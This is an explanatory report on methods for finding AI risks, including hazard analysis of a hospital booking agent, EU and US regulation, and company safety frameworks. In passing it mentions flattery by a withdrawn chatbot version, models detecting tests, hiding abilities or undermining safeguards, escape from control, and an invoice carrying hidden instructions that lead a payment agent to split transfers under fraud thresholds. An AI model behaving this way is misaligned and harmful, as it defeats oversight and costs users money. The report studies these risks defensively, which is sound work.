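| 1976 | Joseph Weizenbaum describes how quickly people became emotionally involved with ELIZA, the simple chatbot he had written in the 1960s | Named in research |
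| December 2021 | Laura Weidinger and colleagues include overreliance on human-like chatbots in their list of language-model risks | Listed, in general terms |
| 2022 | Linnea Laestadius and colleagues publish a study of "emotional dependence" on Replika, a companion chatbot | Named in its modern form |
| February–March 2023 | Replika users describe grief after the company removes romantic features; a Belgian newspaper reports the suicide of a man who had confided in a chatbot for six weeks | Reported harm |
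| August 2024 | The MIT AI Risk Repository mentions emotional dependence in its definition of overreliance | Listed explicitly |
| August 2024 | OpenAI reports that some early testers of GPT-4o's voice mode spoke to it as if they had formed a bond | Noticed by a company |
| March 2025 | OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab publish a four-week trial with about 1,000 people, in which heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent | Studied by a company |
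| September–November 2025 | The 272-expert Delphi panel rates overreliance | Ranked by experts |
| October 2025 | OpenAI adds emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models | Tested for routinely |

For most of the 45 years between Weizenbaum's book and Weidinger's list, few people had a chatbot worth depending on. A company that had set up tests in 1990 would have had nothing to test, so the gap was not really a delay. Weizenbaum was right that people respond emotionally to a machine that seems to listen, even if they know how simple it is.

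The harmful delay came later, between identifying the risk and routinely testing for it. By the end of 2022 the risk was on a well-known list and an academic study had named it in its title. Reports of serious harm followed within months. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had killed himself sued Character.AI, the maker of the chatbot he had been talking to. OpenAI did not add the risk to its routine testing until October 2025, about two and a half years after the Belgian report. It is difficult to prove what a chatbot contributed to any one death, but a company doesn't need that proof to start measuring how attached its users are.

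So researchers named the risk in time, and the main delay was in turning the listed risk into a test. Part of the reason may be that the catalogue heading, "overreliance", is so broad. It also covers a lawyer who trusts a made-up citation, so a company could claim to have tested for it by checking factual accuracy. In May 2025, after withdrawing a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, OpenAI also admitted that it had no specific test for flattery before release and had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It might have noticed this use earlier by scanning its users' conversations. There is also a commercial reason for the delay, since a user who feels attached to a chatbot is likely to keep using it.

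Experts ranked the risk only after all this, and the panel rated overreliance low for severity. Saeri and colleagues still call it an "emerging" risk, in contrast to familiar ones such as fraud. The low rating may be right for the years to 2030. It may also come from using a scale built around deaths and financial losses to rate a harm that consists of slightly worse friendships for many people.

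LEAP's experts do expect more people to use AI in ways that could lead to such harm. Their median forecast is that the share of adults using AI for companionship or emotional support at least once a day will rise from 6% in 2025 to 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040. In the 2026 survey, 68% of experts thought AI would make people in the US worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. Two-thirds of the public agreed, but only about half of the superforecasters did.

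### Hindsight, prevention and late dates

A panel that issues many warnings can look prescient by luck. Suppose it lists 20 possible crimes, each with an independent 30% chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%, and on average six will. Journalists will remember those six. The conservation review avoids this problem by reporting on all 15 topics, including the three that never emerged. A fair assessment of the UCL experts would likewise cover the other 19 crimes they listed as well as deepfakes.

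Vague wording has much the same effect. The forecast "criminals will misuse AI" was almost certain to come true, but "criminals will use cloned voices to impersonate people" could have been wrong. The most convincing way to deal with hindsight is to collect people's expectations before they know the answer, as the insecure-code survey did. The retailer can do this easily by asking its panel every January to name the three new problems they expect that year.

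Anyone who says a predicted harm didn't happen because people heeded the warning should be able to name the measure, who took it and when. Driverless vehicles may have remained uncommon as weapons because manufacturers secured them well, or because there were so few of them. This defence doesn't apply to the forecasts of AI's abilities, where the events came earlier than predicted. It doesn't apply to voice cloning either, because the fraud happened despite timely warnings.

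A better defence is that forecasters can foresee a risk and still get its date wrong. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI might match human abilities, based on how much computing power it would need and how fast the supply was growing. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing that more computing power would drive the present boom, at a time when many critics disagreed. Her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. A government that had followed her reasoning would have watched the construction of data centres and understood why it mattered, instead of setting the issue aside for a decade or two because of the date.

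The second government is a problem for this defence, because many readers of a forecast remember only the date. Experts have also been slow to change their views. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert still gave 2050 as the year when most of the panel would agree, if it ever did, that AI could outperform skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. On an earlier question about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, 74% of participants changed their answers by no more than one point on a ten-point scale over nine months.

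The retailer can avoid this problem by comparing the cost of acting too early with the cost of acting too late. Suppose adding a refund cap takes £500 of an engineer's time, and forged notes would cost the retailer £30,000 in the year they arrive. The cap is worth adding now if the chance that they arrive within a year is above 500 ÷ 30,000, or 1.7%. A panel might reasonably guess that forged notes won't become common until 2030, but few of its members would be 98.3% sure that they won't arrive next year.

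## Can risk sources be found without examining the system or asking its users?

The retailer's missing refund cap was a gap in its own payment settings, which no catalogue or journal describes. Critics of catalogues, papers, panels and scans make the broader point that these methods collect what people already say about AI, but each system also has risk sources that come from its own settings, staff and customers. Experts can discuss a particular system, as the retailer's panel did, but they depend on an accurate description of it. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) similarly argues that models in real products don't work in isolation, because data teams, managers, users and regulators all influence the result.

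Suppose a hospital has an AI agent arrange its outpatient appointments. When a family doctor sends a referral, the agent texts the patient a date. If she hasn't replied to two texts within a week, the agent closes the referral and writes to the doctor. The MIT checklist would prompt the hospital to think about privacy, errors and unequal treatment, but it would not mention that 400 of the hospital's patients have only a landline number on file and so may never see the texts.

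Safety engineers have techniques for finding problems like this. Ziosi and colleagues point to a large literature on these techniques, but find that it has so far had limited use in frontier AI.

### Fishbone diagrams, guidewords and failure modes

In a fishbone analysis, a team writes the harm at the head of a diagram shaped like a fish skeleton, with a bone for each broad type of cause, such as equipment, people, methods, surroundings, management and money. For each bone, the team keeps asking "why?" until the answers stop being useful. In an aviation example that Koessler and Schuett cite, a tyre fails because the plane has mismatched tyres, and the tyres are mismatched because somebody replaced an old one with a newer version.

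For the hospital, the head of the fish might be "A patient with suspected cancer waits three months to be seen". Repeatedly asking why reveals that the agent closed her referral because she didn't reply, and she didn't reply because the agent had texted a landline. Nobody noticed because the texting software marks every message as sent, whether or not it arrives, and the hospital can do something about that.

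In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team asks how the system could depart from the way it should work. A facilitator divides the process into steps, states what should happen at each one, and reads out guidewords such as "no", "less" and "late". The team writes down what each guideword could mean for that step, along with a cause and an effect. The next table applies six guidewords to one step, in which the agent texts the patient a date and she accepts or declines it.

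| Guideword | What goes wrong | Possible cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | She gets no text | Her record has only a landline number | The agent closes her referral |
| More | She gets two offers | Two departments referred her on the same day | She ignores the second as a duplicate |
| Part of | The text stops halfway | The texting software has a length limit | She misses the instruction not to eat, and staff cancel her scan |
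| Other than | Somebody else gets the text | A 17-year-old's record has a parent's number | The parent learns which clinic she attends |
| Late | The offer is out of date | The clinic diary updates only overnight | She turns up to a cancelled clinic |
| Reverse | Her "yes" becomes a "no" | The software passes on only the first word of "No problem, see you then" | The agent gives her slot away |

A general list of AI risks would cover several of these effects under headings such as privacy or lack of robustness, but would be much less likely to name their causes. None of the six causes is a fault in the AI model, so testing the model alone wouldn't reveal them either.

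The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is similar to HAZOP but quicker. The facilitator asks "what if?" questions about things like timing and amount, such as "What if the agent sends a whole month's texts at once?" or "What if it stops working for a day?" Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists how each part of a system can fail. Teams often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. An undelivered text might score 9 × 4 × 8 = 288 and a misspelt clinic name 2 × 5 × 2 = 20, so the hospital would deal with undelivered texts first.

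### Which techniques suit AI developers?

Koessler and Schuett found more than 100 risk assessment techniques in other industries and picked ten for companies that want to build AI as capable as people. They were looking for techniques suited to catastrophic risks. The next table gives their verdicts on the techniques most relevant to finding risk sources.

| Technique | Verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
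| Taxonomies | Strongly recommended | Reveal gaps and supply categories for other techniques |
| Scenario analysis | Recommended | Reasons forward from current trends to future risks |
| Fishbone | Recommended | Simple and quick; reasons back from a harm |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Encouraged | Covers complex interactions, but is slow to learn and use |
| HAZOP and FMEA | Left out | Come from hardware engineering; may be too simple where causes interact |
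| SWIFT | Left out | Resembles the fishbone, which allows more freedom and produces a diagram |

They recommend taxonomies most strongly, but warn that a taxonomy takes a long time to build and will most likely miss some risks. They therefore want companies to keep at least two complementary taxonomies for catastrophic risks and to review them regularly, for example every three or six months.

They also point out that a fishbone team will miss any cause that belongs to a category it forgot. Asking "why?" may produce nothing new about a problem that people have thought about for years. More seriously, the diagram can't show causes that reinforce each other. Suppose the hospital's agent double-books patients who have missed appointments before. Those patients wait longer in a crowded clinic, and some give up and leave. The clinic records them as absent, so the agent double-books them even more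 often. A fishbone diagram could have "double-booking" on one bone and "missed appointments" on another without showing the loop. For such cases Koessler and Schuett recommend causal mapping, in which a group draws arrows between events and looks for loops.

Their reasons for leaving out HAZOP seem right for a developer whose model has thousands of uses, but apply less to the hospital. Booking an appointment follows a fixed order of steps, each with a clear purpose, and HAZOP works well on that kind of process. The hospital would still need another technique to find the double-booking loop.

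### System-theoretic analysis

STPA deals with harms that can arise even when every part of a system works as designed. Engineers already use it in aviation, rail and car making. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out four stages, which the hospital could follow like this:

1. State the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions, such as a closed referral for a patient who still needs to see a doctor.
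2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The agent makes bookings, a clerk can overrule it, and a manager sets the clerk's targets.
3. Take each control action, such as closing a referral, and ask four questions. Could it cause a hazard if nobody does it, if somebody does it when they shouldn't, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts for the wrong length of time?
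4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

In the last stage, the hospital might discover that the clerk expects the agent to phone urgent patients who don't reply, while the person who wrote the agent's instructions left that job to the clerk. An FMEA team could easily miss this because nothing has broken.

Mylius applied STPA to the safeguards around an AI agent inside an AI company, and found human and organisational causes of harm that an existing safety argument had not made explicit. That argument was only a sketch, so it was fairly easy to improve on, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. STPA's inventors claim that it finds more causes than other techniques, but Koessler and Schuett report that this is still disputed and that STPA may find different causes rather than more.

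STPA has a reputation for being slow. Mylius responds by citing a pilot at Google, in which two engineers applied it part-time for five months. They found defects in an online service, and if Google had known about them from the start, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot was worthwhile for Google, but five months is a long time for a hospital department. Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with a simpler technique and using STPA only for the complex parts.

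A harder problem is that people may disagree about which losses belong on the list that STPA starts with. *From Silos to Systems* contrasts AI with aviation, where everyone agrees that a plane that could crash is unsafe. If the hospital's agent gives the earliest slots to whoever answers texts fastest, the manager may call that efficient and a patient who works nights may call it unfair, and the analysts can't settle the disagreement by studying the diagram.

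### Going through a system's aspects

Another adaptation comes from probabilistic risk assessment, in which nuclear and aerospace engineers estimate the likelihood and severity of chains of failures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that the classical version assumes analysts can largely specify those failures in advance. That is much harder with AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, therefore add a search for hazards based on a system's "aspects". They sort these into capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances, and impact domains, meaning the areas of life where harm occurs. Analysts then examine the aspects in three ways:

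- **Bottleneck analysis:** They imagine one aspect at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. If the hospital's agent could text every patient on file, for example, a single bad message might reach 200,000 people.
- **Competence and incompetence:** They look for harm from doing a job well as well as from doing it badly. The agent might book a child into an adult clinic. It might also fill every slot, exactly as the hospital asked, and leave no room for emergencies.
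- **Aspect interaction:** They consider aspects in pairs. The model behind the agent knows a lot of medicine and can exchange texts with patients. Some patients will therefore ask it whether their symptoms can wait, and it may answer.

The unplanned medical advice could be the most dangerous of these. A hospital that thinks it has bought a booking tool has little reason to check a catalogue for the risks of medical advice.

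Analysts can also trace a chain of events forwards from an aspect to a harm, or backwards from a harm to the aspects that made it possible. Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth because they think a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their taxonomy has five levels, and they tell analysts to add to the most detailed ones from other sources, including lists such as the MIT repository. They believe this structure will reveal risks that narrower methods miss. This is plausible, but their argument rests on how they built the taxonomy, not on a trial comparing it with a checklist.

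### Red teaming without set categories

Hazard analysts usually work from a description of the system, which may be wrong, while red teamers use the system itself. Campos and colleagues want developers to start with the literature and then have both their own staff and outsiders probe the model without set categories. They also want the testers to have relevant expertise and enough time and access, and the developer to promise not to interfere with or suppress outsiders' findings. Staff would then sort the findings in stages, perhaps using fishbone diagrams early on and saving detailed risk modelling for the serious ones.

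At the hospital, a tester might pretend to be a patient's husband and ask whether "our" fertility appointment is still on Tuesday. If the agent replies that the appointment is on Thursday, it has confirmed that the woman attends the clinic. Staff who had only asked directly for another person's records would have seen the agent refuse and thought it was safe.

This kind of testing can also miss risks. Wisakanto and colleagues note that failing to make a model do something doesn't prove that it can't, and testers often can't tell whether they have tried hard enough. More capable models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. These limits are reasons to combine red teaming with a systematic method, but most large developers don't promise much of either. Stelling and colleagues gave the median company a score of 16% for risk identification as a whole. Mylius notes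 that companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but don't describe any systematic way of identifying hazards.

### Asking people outside the field

Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, object that literature reviews and expert panels work from the top down, so the harms they find depend on who conducts them. They invited residents of EU countries to write a short story about how generative AI could damage the news within five years. They kept 119 stories after removing those that were off topic or probably AI-written. News consumers wrote 35, content creators such as journalists and copywriters wrote 41, and people who worked in information technology wrote 43.

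All three groups described job losses, errors, bias, sensationalism and trouble telling fact from fiction. The next table lists some of the harms that only one group raised.

| Group | Harms that only this group raised |
|---|---|
| News consumers | Mental harm; misuse of copyright material; tiredness with the media |
| Content creators | Blurred lines between journalism and advertising; AI output that nobody can explain |
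| Technology workers | Loss of control; threats to free expression; lack of regulation |

Surprisingly, copyright came up among the consumers but not among the people who create content for a living. But the groups were small. If one technology worker in 50 would mention a certain harm unprompted, there is a 42% chance that none of the 43 would mention it. The technology workers were also not specialists in AI risk. The study is therefore stronger evidence that asking several groups produces a longer list than it is that lay people and experts worry about different things.

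*My Future with My Chatbot* (2024) is more relevant to the second question. It analyses stories by 106 people in the United States, who could write about good or bad effects of personal chatbots. Forty of the stories included harm to individuals and 26 included harm to society. The writers described people losing skills, creativity and contact with one another, and most were not concerned about malfunctions. Some asked what would still be distinctively human, a concern that the study finds goes beyond earlier impact assessments, which mostly dealt with tangible and measurable risks.

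The story writers' concerns differ sharply from those of developers, since the model cards that Rao and colleagues examined hardly mention risks from the way people interact with AI. They are closer to researchers' concerns. The MIT repository, which came out later in 2024, has headings for loss of human agency and devaluation of human effort, so a company that used it would find at least some of what the story writers feared. It could more easily miss rarer ideas, such as damage to religious life, which the study suggests following up with the people concerned, such as faith groups.

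Both studies recruited people through an online panel, so they left out people who rarely go online. These are the patients the hospital's agent is most likely to fail. The writers were also imagining a technology in general rather than a particular system.

The hospital could do better by talking to a dozen of its own patients, some of them by phone or in the waiting room. One might explain that her partner reads her messages, so a text that names a clinic could put her in danger. The HAZOP team had considered texts sent to the wrong number, but this danger arises even when the text reaches the right phone. Patients like her would seldom qualify for an expert panel, because organisers usually look for professional experience.

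### What desk research does better

Defenders of desk research argue first that it costs less. Going through the MIT checklist might take £100 of one person's time. If the booking process has 12 steps, a HAZOP team using six guidewords has 72 combinations to discuss. At five minutes each, that takes six hours, which would cost £900 for five members of staff at £30 an hour. That is a small sum compared with the harm of a missed cancer, but a hospital with 40 AI tools would spend £36,000 to analyse them all this way, so it makes sense to use the checklist to decide which tools need the longer study.

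Desk research can also begin before there is a system to examine. A hospital still deciding whether to buy an agent can read about how other agents have failed. Campos and colleagues want developers to do as much of the work as possible before the final training run, leaving mainly measurement and open-ended red teaming for the finished model. Being able to start early is a limited advantage, though, because fishbone analysis, HAZOP and STPA need only a design on paper. Mylius recommends starting STPA early enough to influence the design.

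The best argument for desk research is that it can find effects on society. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system with a small bias, whose harm builds up over many patients and spreads as other healthcare providers adopt similar models. Booking agents could cause harm in the same way. A patient without a mobile phone who loses her place at one hospital can try another, unless every hospital in the region uses the same agent. No test at a single hospital would show this, but a researcher comparing waiting times across the country might notice it.

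An analyst can widen the boundary of a hazard analysis to include other hospitals and regulators, and Wisakanto and colleagues ask analysts to consider harm to society. But someone still has to know how patients behave when they lose their place, which they are more likely to learn from published research than from a diagram of one booking system. Even from the best national study, though, the hospital can't learn which of its own patients have only a landline on file, which a clerk could find out in ten minutes.

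## A short fixed list or an open search?

The hospital's clerk would need only ten minutes to find the patients without mobile phones, but somebody would have to think of asking her. An organisation can't ask every such question, so it has to decide how to divide its time between a set list of risks and a search for others. Regulators can likewise name a few dangers that every AI developer must examine, or require each developer to search for whatever dangers its own model poses.

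### The case for a short list

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most tests of a serious risk. At that rate, a team testing for one risk at a time would need 80 working days for four risks and 480, or nearly two years, for all 24 headings in the MIT repository. The developer would have replaced the model long before the team finished all 24. A company could hire more teams, but specialists in this work are scarce.

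A short list also lets governments compare companies. If every developer tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, officials can see which model helps the most. They learn much less if one company reports on election fraud and another on water use.

The strongest argument for a fixed list is probably that it is easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a company's report covers cyberattacks, but it is much harder to prove that the company didn't look hard enough for a danger nobody had named. A company that resents an open-ended duty can also satisfy it on paper by listing 200 trivial risks.

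### The case for an open search

Testing for four risks, however thoroughly, does not protect a company against a fifth. Betley, Evans and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident, and they would not have known to look for it from any list. Emotional dependence on chatbots was on a list, but under such a broad heading that companies could overlook it.

Naming four risks in law also leads companies to direct staff and budgets to those four, so an employee who notices something else may find that it is nobody's job to investigate. Official lists change slowly, too. The code's drafters suggested reviewing its safety chapter about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases.

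Both sides point to a real danger, but staff can search for risks with a checklist in an afternoon, while a proper test takes weeks. A developer can therefore search widely and test only a few of the risks it finds, as long as it has a sensible way of choosing which ones to test.

### How the EU code combines the two

The code's safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Measure 2.1, companies that sign the code identify "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from such models, in four steps:

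1. **Compile a list.** The company writes down risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to draw on a set of examples that includes major accidents, damage to democratic processes and harm to public mental health. It also uses research, information about similar models, reports of incidents and near misses, and any warnings from the EU's AI Office or scientific panel.
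2. **Analyse each risk.** The company considers the nature of the risk, such as how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. It also looks for sources. The code suggests 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other features of the setting, and says that there may be more.
3. **Select.** The company decides which of the listed risks are systemic and stem from its model.
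4. **Add four specified risks.** These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The company must include them whatever its own search found.

The company then writes scenarios for how each selected risk could lead to harm. It must analyse all the selected risks. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers don't suit them.

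The third step is the weak point. Suppose a developer puts emotional dependence on its first list, under public mental health. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer could argue that people grew attached to ELIZA in the 1960s, so the risk isn't specific to advanced models. A critic could reply that a model with a natural voice and a memory of past conversations creates a much stronger attachment. The critic seems to have the better argument, but the developer is the first to decide whether the risk counts as systemic.

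The AI Office can check that decision because the company has to document its search in a report on the model. The public usually can't, because companies need to publish only summaries of these reports, and only under limited conditions (CSET, 2025). An outside researcher may therefore never learn that a company considered a risk and dropped it.

### Where the code's information comes from

Measure 3.1 lists ways to gather information that isn't tied to one model. Companies use this information both to compile the first list of risks and to analyse the ones they select. Most of the measure's suggestions match one of the four methods.

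| Suggestion in Measure 3.1 | Closest method |
|---|---|
| Incident databases and other records of past incidents | Catalogue, though of past harms rather than possible risks |
| Literature reviews | Published research |
| Expert interviews and panels | Expert elicitation |
| Web searches; market analyses of other models | Horizon scanning |
| Forecasts of general trends, such as the use of computing power | Horizon scanning or expert elicitation |
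| Interviews, surveys and consultations with lay people, including vulnerable groups | None of the four |
| Reviews of training data, for example for signs of tampering | None of the four |

Consulting lay people is a good addition because expert panels seldom include them. The list omits risk catalogues, although the code's appendices work like a short one and a literature review should turn up the others. A bigger weakness is that the listed methods are only examples. A company can choose among them, so it could run a few web searches and claim to have followed the measure. The AI Office would then have to argue that the search was too shallow for the risk.

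Companies also commit to monitoring how people use a model after its release. The suggested methods include reading public forums and social media, which amounts to horizon scanning. At a meeting in July 2026, the AI Office told signatories that data on actual use can be used in several steps of the risk assessment, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). Such data could help a developer notice that many people are using a general chatbot as a therapist.

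The AI Office does some scanning itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory forum. The Office could pass such findings to companies for their lists, even without the permanent foresight unit that the drafters wanted.

### Forecasting the next tier together

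Under Measure 1.1, signatories estimate when they will first have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their models so far. Suppose a developer defines three tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model can find flaws in a program with an expert's guidance, a Tier 2 model can break into a small company's network alone, and a Tier 3 model can shut down a power grid alone. The developer's best model is in Tier 1, and the developer estimates a 20% chance of reaching Tier 2 within six months and a 60% chance within a year. If the safeguards for Tier 2 take nine months to build, there is at least a 20% chance that a Tier 2 model will be ready before they are, so the developer should start building them now.

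The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company must explain its assumptions. Companies may also use surveys and combined forecasts produced with other developers. A developer could learn from these that its rivals expect Tier 2 much sooner than it does. But each company defines its own tiers, so they would first have to agree on what to forecast.

Forecasters have tended to expect new AI abilities later than they arrived, so companies would be wise to plan for the early end of the forecast range. These forecasts are useful only for risks that already have tiers, so they help companies time their work on the fixed list but add little to the open search.

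### What the law requires

The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties for these models are mandatory, and enforcement began in August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that only harmonised standards, which are official European technical standards, can bring a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company complies with the Act. CSET's 2025 claim that signing the code brings this presumption therefore appears to be wrong. The Commission has not yet requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

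The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Article 9 requires providers of these systems to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This is an open search with a limit. A provider that overlooked a trick described in several security papers would have failed in its duty, but nobody could fairly blame it for missing a danger that surprised the whole field. The duty grows as research is published, because providers can then foresee dangers that were once surprising.

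The EU postponed these rules in 2026, partly because the standards meant to explain them were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. The only harmonised standard published by October 2026 covers quality management, and European Parliament Research lists the rest as still under development. The European standard on risk management is therefore still a draft, so a provider can't yet rely on it to show that its search was good enough.

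California chose a fixed list. The text of its law SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
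- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
- escape the control of its developer or user

Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks. The definition is clear enough to enforce, but it leaves out a lot. Emotional dependence would not qualify, however many people it hurt, because the harm comes from many separate conversations. Harmful manipulation, one of the EU's four specified risks, is not on the list either.

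New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). From January 2027, a Californian department will advise each year on which models and developers California's law should cover, but its task doesn't include the definition. From 2028, a New York office will report each year and can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act. That gives New York an easier way to add a risk, although legislators would still have to agree.

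| Rules | Risks that companies must look for | How a new risk is added | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Four specified risks, plus systemic risks that the company finds | The company adds it after its own search | Voluntary |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | The duty covers it once providers can foresee it | Not yet in application |
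| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks of three kinds | Legislators amend the law | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | Legislators amend the law, perhaps after a yearly report | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the start date for SB 53 and reports that a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, starts in 2027. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers that break the act could face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

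In late November 2026 no federal statute overrode state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress could still change this by passing the FRONTIER Act, a pending bill that would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors now proposes to let stricter state laws stand.

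Putting a fixed list of risks into law doesn't guarantee safe models. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no Californian law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The state requires developers to explain how they assess the three kinds of catastrophe, but largely lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

### What AI companies track

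Large developers mostly use short lists in their own safety frameworks. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It set thresholds for each and required stronger safeguards for any model that reached one. It also planned research, without setting thresholds, on five other areas: nuclear and radiological risks, long-range autonomy, models that copy themselves, models that hide their abilities in tests, and models that undermine safeguards.

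OpenAI added a risk to its tracked list only if it was plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what was possible before, and if the harm would be either sudden or impossible to repair. These criteria keep the list short. They also exclude risks that nobody yet knows how to measure and slow harms such as emotional dependence. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its routine tests later that year, outside this framework, so a company may test for risks that its framework leaves out.

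Companies have also disagreed about what belongs on the list. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, since replaced, had thresholds for weapons and for AI research and development, but treated cyber operations only as something to investigate. The EU's four specified risks help here because a signatory has to assess manipulation whether or not its own framework includes it. According to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), OpenAI set out how its practices align with the code in July 2026.

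The main criticism of company frameworks is that they look mostly at what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues contrast the frameworks' thresholds with those in US aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The aviation threshold limits the probability of a disaster, whereas reaching an AI capability threshold shows only that a disaster has become possible. Capability thresholds also don't account for who has access to the model or which tools it can use. Ziosi and colleagues add that they work poorly for harms that performance tests don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

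Developers can reasonably defend starting with a model's capabilities when the concern is mass casualties. They can measure those capabilities before release, but they can't know how thousands of customers will set the model up, and a model without useful knowledge of weapons can't help anyone build one. They should still account for the tools and access that they themselves provide.

A short list doesn't always lead to thorough testing. CSET cites a 2025 review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

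### A bank that lets an agent move money

Suppose a bank in Ireland plans to let an AI agent make payments for its customers. A customer uploads a plumber's invoice, types "pay this" and taps to confirm. The agent can send up to €5,000 a day from each account, and the bank's fraud team checks any single payment above €1,000.

The rules on AI give this bank little help in finding risks. The EU code is for the model's developer. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets credit, but not ordinary payments. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that buying an AI application would not by itself make the bank a developer under that act, even if it had customers in New York. A fraud that cost 1,000 customers €300 each would be far too small to meet the American definitions of catastrophe. The bank has duties under banking law, but it has to do most of the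 search for risks itself.

It begins by sending one open question to a panel: "How could this agent send money that the customer doesn't want to send?" The panel includes a fraud investigator, a payments engineer, a branch employee and an adviser from a domestic abuse charity. They reply in writing before they see any checklist. Meanwhile, two staff members go through the MIT headings, then read the research on the most worrying entries. The panel meets after the other lists are ready. A scanner starts work on the first day and continues after launch.

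The results in the next table are invented, but they show how the methods can overlap.

| Method and timing | Risks found | Found by no other method | Example that only this method found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue, days 1–2 | 18 | 5 | The agent misreads amounts more often when customers write in poor English |
| Published research, days 3–7 | 14 | 3 | Customers stop reading the confirmation screen because the agent is usually right |
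| Expert panel, written answers by day 2 and a meeting on day 8 | 16 | 6 | The agent splits €4,000 into five payments of €800, so the fraud team never checks them |
| Horizon scanning, from day 1 | 6 | 2 | Customers give their log-ins to outside AI assistants, so the bank can't tell who approved a payment |

The bank ends up with 31 different risks. Two or more methods found 15 of them, and all four found the risk of an invoice with hidden instructions for the agent. Without the panel, the bank would have had 25 risks and missed the split payments.

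Staff find the most serious problem only when they combine the entries. A criminal sends a customer an invoice for €4,000 with hidden instructions for the agent to pay it in small amounts. The agent makes five payments, the customer confirms without reading, and the fraud team sees no payment above €1,000. No single method found all three parts of this problem, so somebody should check the finished list for entries that make each other worse. In this case, the bank can apply its fraud check to the total that a customer sends to a new payee in a day.

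### When to stop and when to repeat

The bank should choose its stopping rule before the search begins, because it will later face pressure to launch. A practical rule is for staff to write an answer beside every heading on the checklist and every permission the agent has, then keep searching until ten more documents or interviews in a row produce no risk that would make the bank change the agent's design, limits or checks.

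Ten in a row is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the ten were a random sample of all the sources the bank could consult, the bank could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of the remaining sources would reveal such a risk (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). The evidence would be weaker still if all ten came from the same profession.

So the bank shouldn't launch the agent with its full powers. It could start with 500 customers and a limit of €200 a day for each, so the most it could lose in a day would be €100,000. Unlike a safeguard against one particular trick, a payment limit also reduces the damage from risks nobody has thought of.

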